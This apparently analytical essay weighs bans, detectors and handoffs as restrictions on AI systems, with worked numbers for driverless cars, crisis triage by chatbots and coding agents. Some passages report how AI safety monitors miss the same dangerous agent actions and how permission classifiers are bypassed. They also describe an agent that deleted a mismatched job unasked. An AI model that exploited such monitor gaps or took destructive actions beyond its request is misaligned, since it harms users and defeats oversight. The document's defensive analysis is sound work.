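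Take again a system that people use a million times, with 100 triggers among those uses. Suppose it fails at 20% of the triggers it meets without help. With no restriction, that makes 20 failures. (All these figures are invented.)

A ban covers 10% of use and 80% of the triggers, a concentration of 8. The system still encounters 20 triggers and fails on four of them. The ban blocks 100,000 uses, or 6,250 for each failure it prevents.

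A detector with 95% sensitivity passes 95 of 100 triggers to a receiver. The system handles the other five alone and fails on one. If 10% of the handoffs end in failure, that adds 9.5 failures, for a total of 10.5. If only 2% do, the total is 2.9.

With both the ban and the detector, the system meets 20 triggers and the detector catches 19. At a handoff error rate of 10%, handoffs cause 1.9 failures and the missed trigger adds 0.2, for a total of 2.1.

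The detector alone therefore beats the ban with good handoffs and loses to it with mediocre ones. If *h* is the handoff error rate, the two are equal when 1 + 95*h* = 4, which gives an *h* of about 3.2%. More generally, if the system fails at a share *f* of triggers without help, the ban covers a share *t* of triggers and the detector has a sensitivity of *s*, the break-even handoff error is:

*h* = *f* × (1 − *t*/*s*)

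If the detector's sensitivity is no higher than the ban's share of triggers, the detector can't outperform the ban, even with perfect handoffs. Outperforming the ban is much easier when the trigger is less concentrated. If the ban covered only 40% of triggers, it would leave 12 failures, and the detector would do better with a handoff error of up to about 11.6%.

A better system also needs better handoffs. If it failed at only 5% of triggers without help, the break-even error would drop to about 0.8%. If each of the five steps after detection works 95% of the time, about 23% of handoffs fail, more than the 20% of triggers the original system mishandles without help. For the original system to match the ban, each step would have to work about 99.4% of the time.

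### What could reverse the ranking

The comparison so far leaves out the harm from false alarms, the harm from doing without the system, and the triggers that nobody has named. The next table adds each of these separately, using the 1% false-alarm rate from the earlier detector example.

| What the comparison includes | No restriction | Ban | Detector, 10% handoff error | Detector, 2% handoff error | Ban and detector, 10% handoff error |
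|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named triggers only | 20 | 4 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| One false alarm in 1,000 does as much harm as a failure | 20 | 4 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
| Substitutes cause one extra failure per 10,000 banned uses | 20 | 14 | 10.5 | 2.9 | 12.1 |
| 50 unnamed triggers, 80% of them inside the ban | 30 | 6 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 4.1 |
| 50 unnamed triggers, spread evenly | 30 | 13 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 11.1 |

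The detector raises about 10,000 false alarms, so even rare harm from them is enough to make the ban the best choice. With a handoff error of 2%, the detector is better than the ban only if fewer than one false alarm in about 9,000 does as much harm as a failure. A chatbot that asks unnecessary questions would easily meet that condition, but a car that brakes hard on a freeway for no reason might not.

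The ban does more harm than leaving the system alone if whatever people use instead causes more than one extra failure in 6,250 uses. The substitute may also mishandle the trigger, as the five human drivers who passed the school bus in Austin did. If people took over all the banned uses and mishandled 8% of the 80 triggers among them, the ban's total would rise from 4 to 10.4, about the same as the detector's total with mediocre handoffs.

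The ban does better if the unnamed triggers cluster in the same place as the named ones. The detector in this example catches no unnamed triggers, because its developers trained it only on triggers they knew about. If the unnamed triggers are spread evenly, the ban and the better detector are almost equal. A regulator can't measure how unnamed triggers cluster, but can look for domains where several kinds of failure have already appeared.

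### Safeguards that fail together

The failure rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. Two safeguards that each fail 2% of the time would then both fail once in 2,500 times. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same conditions.

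Suppose a driverless car encounters fog on 2% of its trips. Its driving software and a separate detector each miss a stopped vehicle 1% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog. Each safeguard fails about 2% of the time overall, so multiplying their failure rates gives a joint failure once in about 2,550 encounters. They actually fail together once in about 196, nearly always in fog. If a remote assistant watches through the same cameras and has the same error rates, multiplying gives a chance of all three failing that is more than 300 times too low.

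Engineers call this *common-cause failure*. *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, a 2018 report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines it as the failure of several redundant components from a shared cause. The cause can be organisational, such as a poor maintenance process. In AI, one team might label the training data for both the driving software and the detector, and overlook the same situations in both.

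According to the report, a successful test of the backup equipment after one component fails also does not rule out a common cause. San Francisco's blackout of December 2025 was such a cause, and no test on an ordinary day would have revealed it. The power cut darkened the traffic signals and overloaded remote assistance. It also hit some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company began returning cars to its depots at about 3 pm, two hours before remote assistance fell behind.

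A simple measure of this dependence is the *beta factor*, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as the share of a component's failures that come from events disabling the whole group. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of triggers, with a beta factor of 10%. A common cause then defeats both on 0.5% of triggers, and separate mistakes coincide on about another 0.2%. Together the detectors miss about 0.7% of triggers, nearly three times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent. Adding more detectors with the same weakness can't reduce the miss rate below 0.5%.

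Even a correct beta factor for each pair doesn't determine how many components in a large group will fail together. In that paper's most stressed scenario, every model had the same dependence between pairs, but the average number of components that failed together at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15 out of 30. A fleet operator therefore has to ask how many cars one event could stop.

Using different designers doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also cites a study of programs written by twelve AI models, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved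 reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent.

Combining different kinds of safeguards can work better than combining similar ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. One of the models and a set of fixed text-matching rules both missed only 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. Adding more rules made the rule set more accurate alone, but caught none of the actions that both language models had missed. Developers should therefore test what a new safeguard adds to the existing ones, as well as how accurate it is alone.

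Common causes also affect the comparison with the ban. The first calculation assumed that the system would handle four of the five triggers the detector missed. If the conditions that make the detector miss a trigger also make the system fail, the system might fail at all five. The detector would then leave at least five failures, more than the ban would, however good the handoffs were.

In conversation, a friend's reassurance could have a similar effect to fog. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health changed its advice on borderline cases in 13.3% of responses when someone had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Nearly all the changed advice was still clinically acceptable, but a second model given the same reassurance could misjudge the same cases.

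One solution is to ban use in the condition that defeats the other safeguards. In the driving example, keeping the cars parked in fog would give up 2% of trips. On the remaining trips, the software and the detector would fail together only once in 10,000 encounters.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A regulator who has chosen a restriction still has to decide how to write it. Legal scholars distinguish *rules*, whose content lawmakers set in advance, from *standards*, whose content an official or court decides afterwards. For example, "No driverless cars on freeways" is a rule, while "Drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human" is a standard.

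Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily work out what it requires. This favours a rule for stopped school buses, which cars meet every school day, because the regulator works out the details once and every company can use them. A detailed rule may not be worth writing for a situation that may come up once in ten years.

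Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and detailed laws. A ban on freeway driving stops many harmless trips mainly because it is simple. The regulator could write a more detailed rule, such as a ban within a mile of scheduled roadworks, without having to judge each case afterwards.

The regulator may not know how much a restriction will cost a company. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* points out that under a standard, the company acts first and the regulator can learn about its costs from what it does. But the company may then have to change course, so standards are more attractive when that costs little. A developer can often revise a chatbot's crisis protocol in days, but a hospital that has reorganised its staff around a diagnostic tool can't easily reverse that.

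Neither a rule nor a standard is enough on its own for a capability gap. A rule that names specific triggers misses the others. A standard covers those too, but it may be unclear what the standard required of a company until someone has been hurt. A regulator can use a rule for the weakness it knows about and a standard for everything else. The two can also be set at different levels of law. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) discusses how specific legislation, regulation and voluntary standards should each be on nine safety practices for the most capable AI models. For driverless cars, a legislature could require companies to restrict driving promptly when they know of a dangerous weakness, and a regulator could then specify which streets and hours the restriction covers and revise them as the evidence changes.

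### Four questions for choosing a restriction

The model's results are only as accurate as its inputs, which a regulator or laboratory will rarely know exactly. Rough answers to four questions can still rule out some options.

How concentrated are the triggers? A ban is cheap only if a small, easily checked part of ordinary use contains most of them.

The possible responses depend on how early anyone can see a trigger coming. A company that knows a day ahead can plan a closure, and a system with a minute's warning may be able to ask a person. With two seconds' warning, the system has to respond by itself. The earliest warning may come from a weather service or a power company rather than the system's own sensors.

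The number of lost uses or false alarms worth accepting to prevent one failure depends on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. In the invented case, preventing one failure means losing 6,250 uses under the ban, or accepting about 585 false alarms with the better detector. Making the harm reversible is often the best first step, because it also helps with triggers nobody has named.

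The receiver must handle these triggers better than the system would alone, and must still be available when many requests arrive together.

### Dark traffic lights

On an ordinary day, a driverless car could meet a dark traffic light almost anywhere, so the company can't avoid the problem by keeping cars out of one small area. During a blackout, most of the dark lights are in the area without power. The company can also see a blackout developing. The San Francisco blackout took about five hours to overwhelm remote assistance.

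A car that crosses at the wrong moment could kill someone. A stopped car usually does much less harm, but the blackout showed that this depends on where it stops. Handing the decision to remote assistants may work well for one car at one dark light, but they were too slow when hundreds of cars needed them.

These answers support a handoff for an isolated dark traffic light and a temporary ban on new trips during a blackout. Cars already in the area could treat the lights as four-way stops without asking for help, and then park. If the cars rarely make mistakes at dark lights, waiting in the intersection for a slow answer could easily be more dangerous than crossing carefully.

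### Psychiatric emergencies in a general chatbot

People can mention a mental health emergency in any conversation, so banning therapy products would cover an unknown and possibly small share of those conversations. Some users disclose the danger, which can be fatal, in their first message, while others disclose it gradually.

Chatbots recognise most of these emergencies when a user describes them fully. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 case descriptions with a language model's help and gave each chatbot all the relevant facts in one message. The chatbots recommended too little urgency in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time advising an assessment within 24–48 hours. In these responses, they often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but cited the lack of suicidal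 intent or current violence as a reason not to treat it as an emergency.

The chatbots' confidence would have been useless for deciding when to hand a case to a human. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all responses, including all 23 missed emergencies. The people taking over would not always agree with each other either. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the same cases, two clinicians chose the same level of urgency only 63% of the time.

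In 97% of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended too much urgency rather than too little. Such advice can harm other people because unnecessary visits crowd emergency departments, as *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* notes. In one study covered by the review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, 60% of users who received overly urgent advice intended to follow it.

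Suppose the chatbot in the invented case told every user flagged by the better detector to go straight to an emergency department, and 60% went. False alarms would cause about 6,000 unnecessary visits, or about 350 for each of the 17 failures prevented. The chatbot could avoid most of these visits by responding to a weak sign with a question, such as whether the person is safe now, and urging immediate help only if the answer or the original message warranted it. It could then check often without sending many people to hospital. Weilnhammer and colleagues' test used single messages, so it can't show how well this would work.

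### An agent about to delete something

Software agents make destructive mistakes in many kinds of tasks, but most of these mistakes involve a few operations. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched for jobs with similar names, picked the closest match and tried to delete it. Banning agents from managing jobs would prevent a lot of useful work, whereas restricting permanent deletion would cover this case and many others.

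The moment before the deletion is early enough to act because the computer can pause, but a detector may fail to flag an action that goes too far. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier, partly because auto mode lets agents edit files in the project folder unchecked. By the break-even formula, a detector that catches only 19% of triggers can't match a ban that covers 80% of them, even if every handoff works perfectly.

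The user is the obvious person to hand a decision to, because they may be the only one who knows which files matter. Asking for approval differs from handing over the whole decision, because a careless approval does harm only if the agent has proposed something dangerous. In the invented example, suppose the detector pauses 95 actions and the agent is wrong about 19 of them. If users refused only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, 17.4 of the original 20 failures would remain. Users would have to refuse about 84% of the dangerous actions to match the ban.

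Moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them should therefore come first, and approval should be required only for the few steps that nobody can undo.

The restriction also has to be tolerable, or people will turn it off. According to Anthropic's August 2026 figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. If the same share of use bypassed the ban in the invented case, and triggers were as common in that share as in the rest, failures would double from four to eight. A holding folder gives users less reason to bypass the protection, because the agent can still clear away files without interrupting them.
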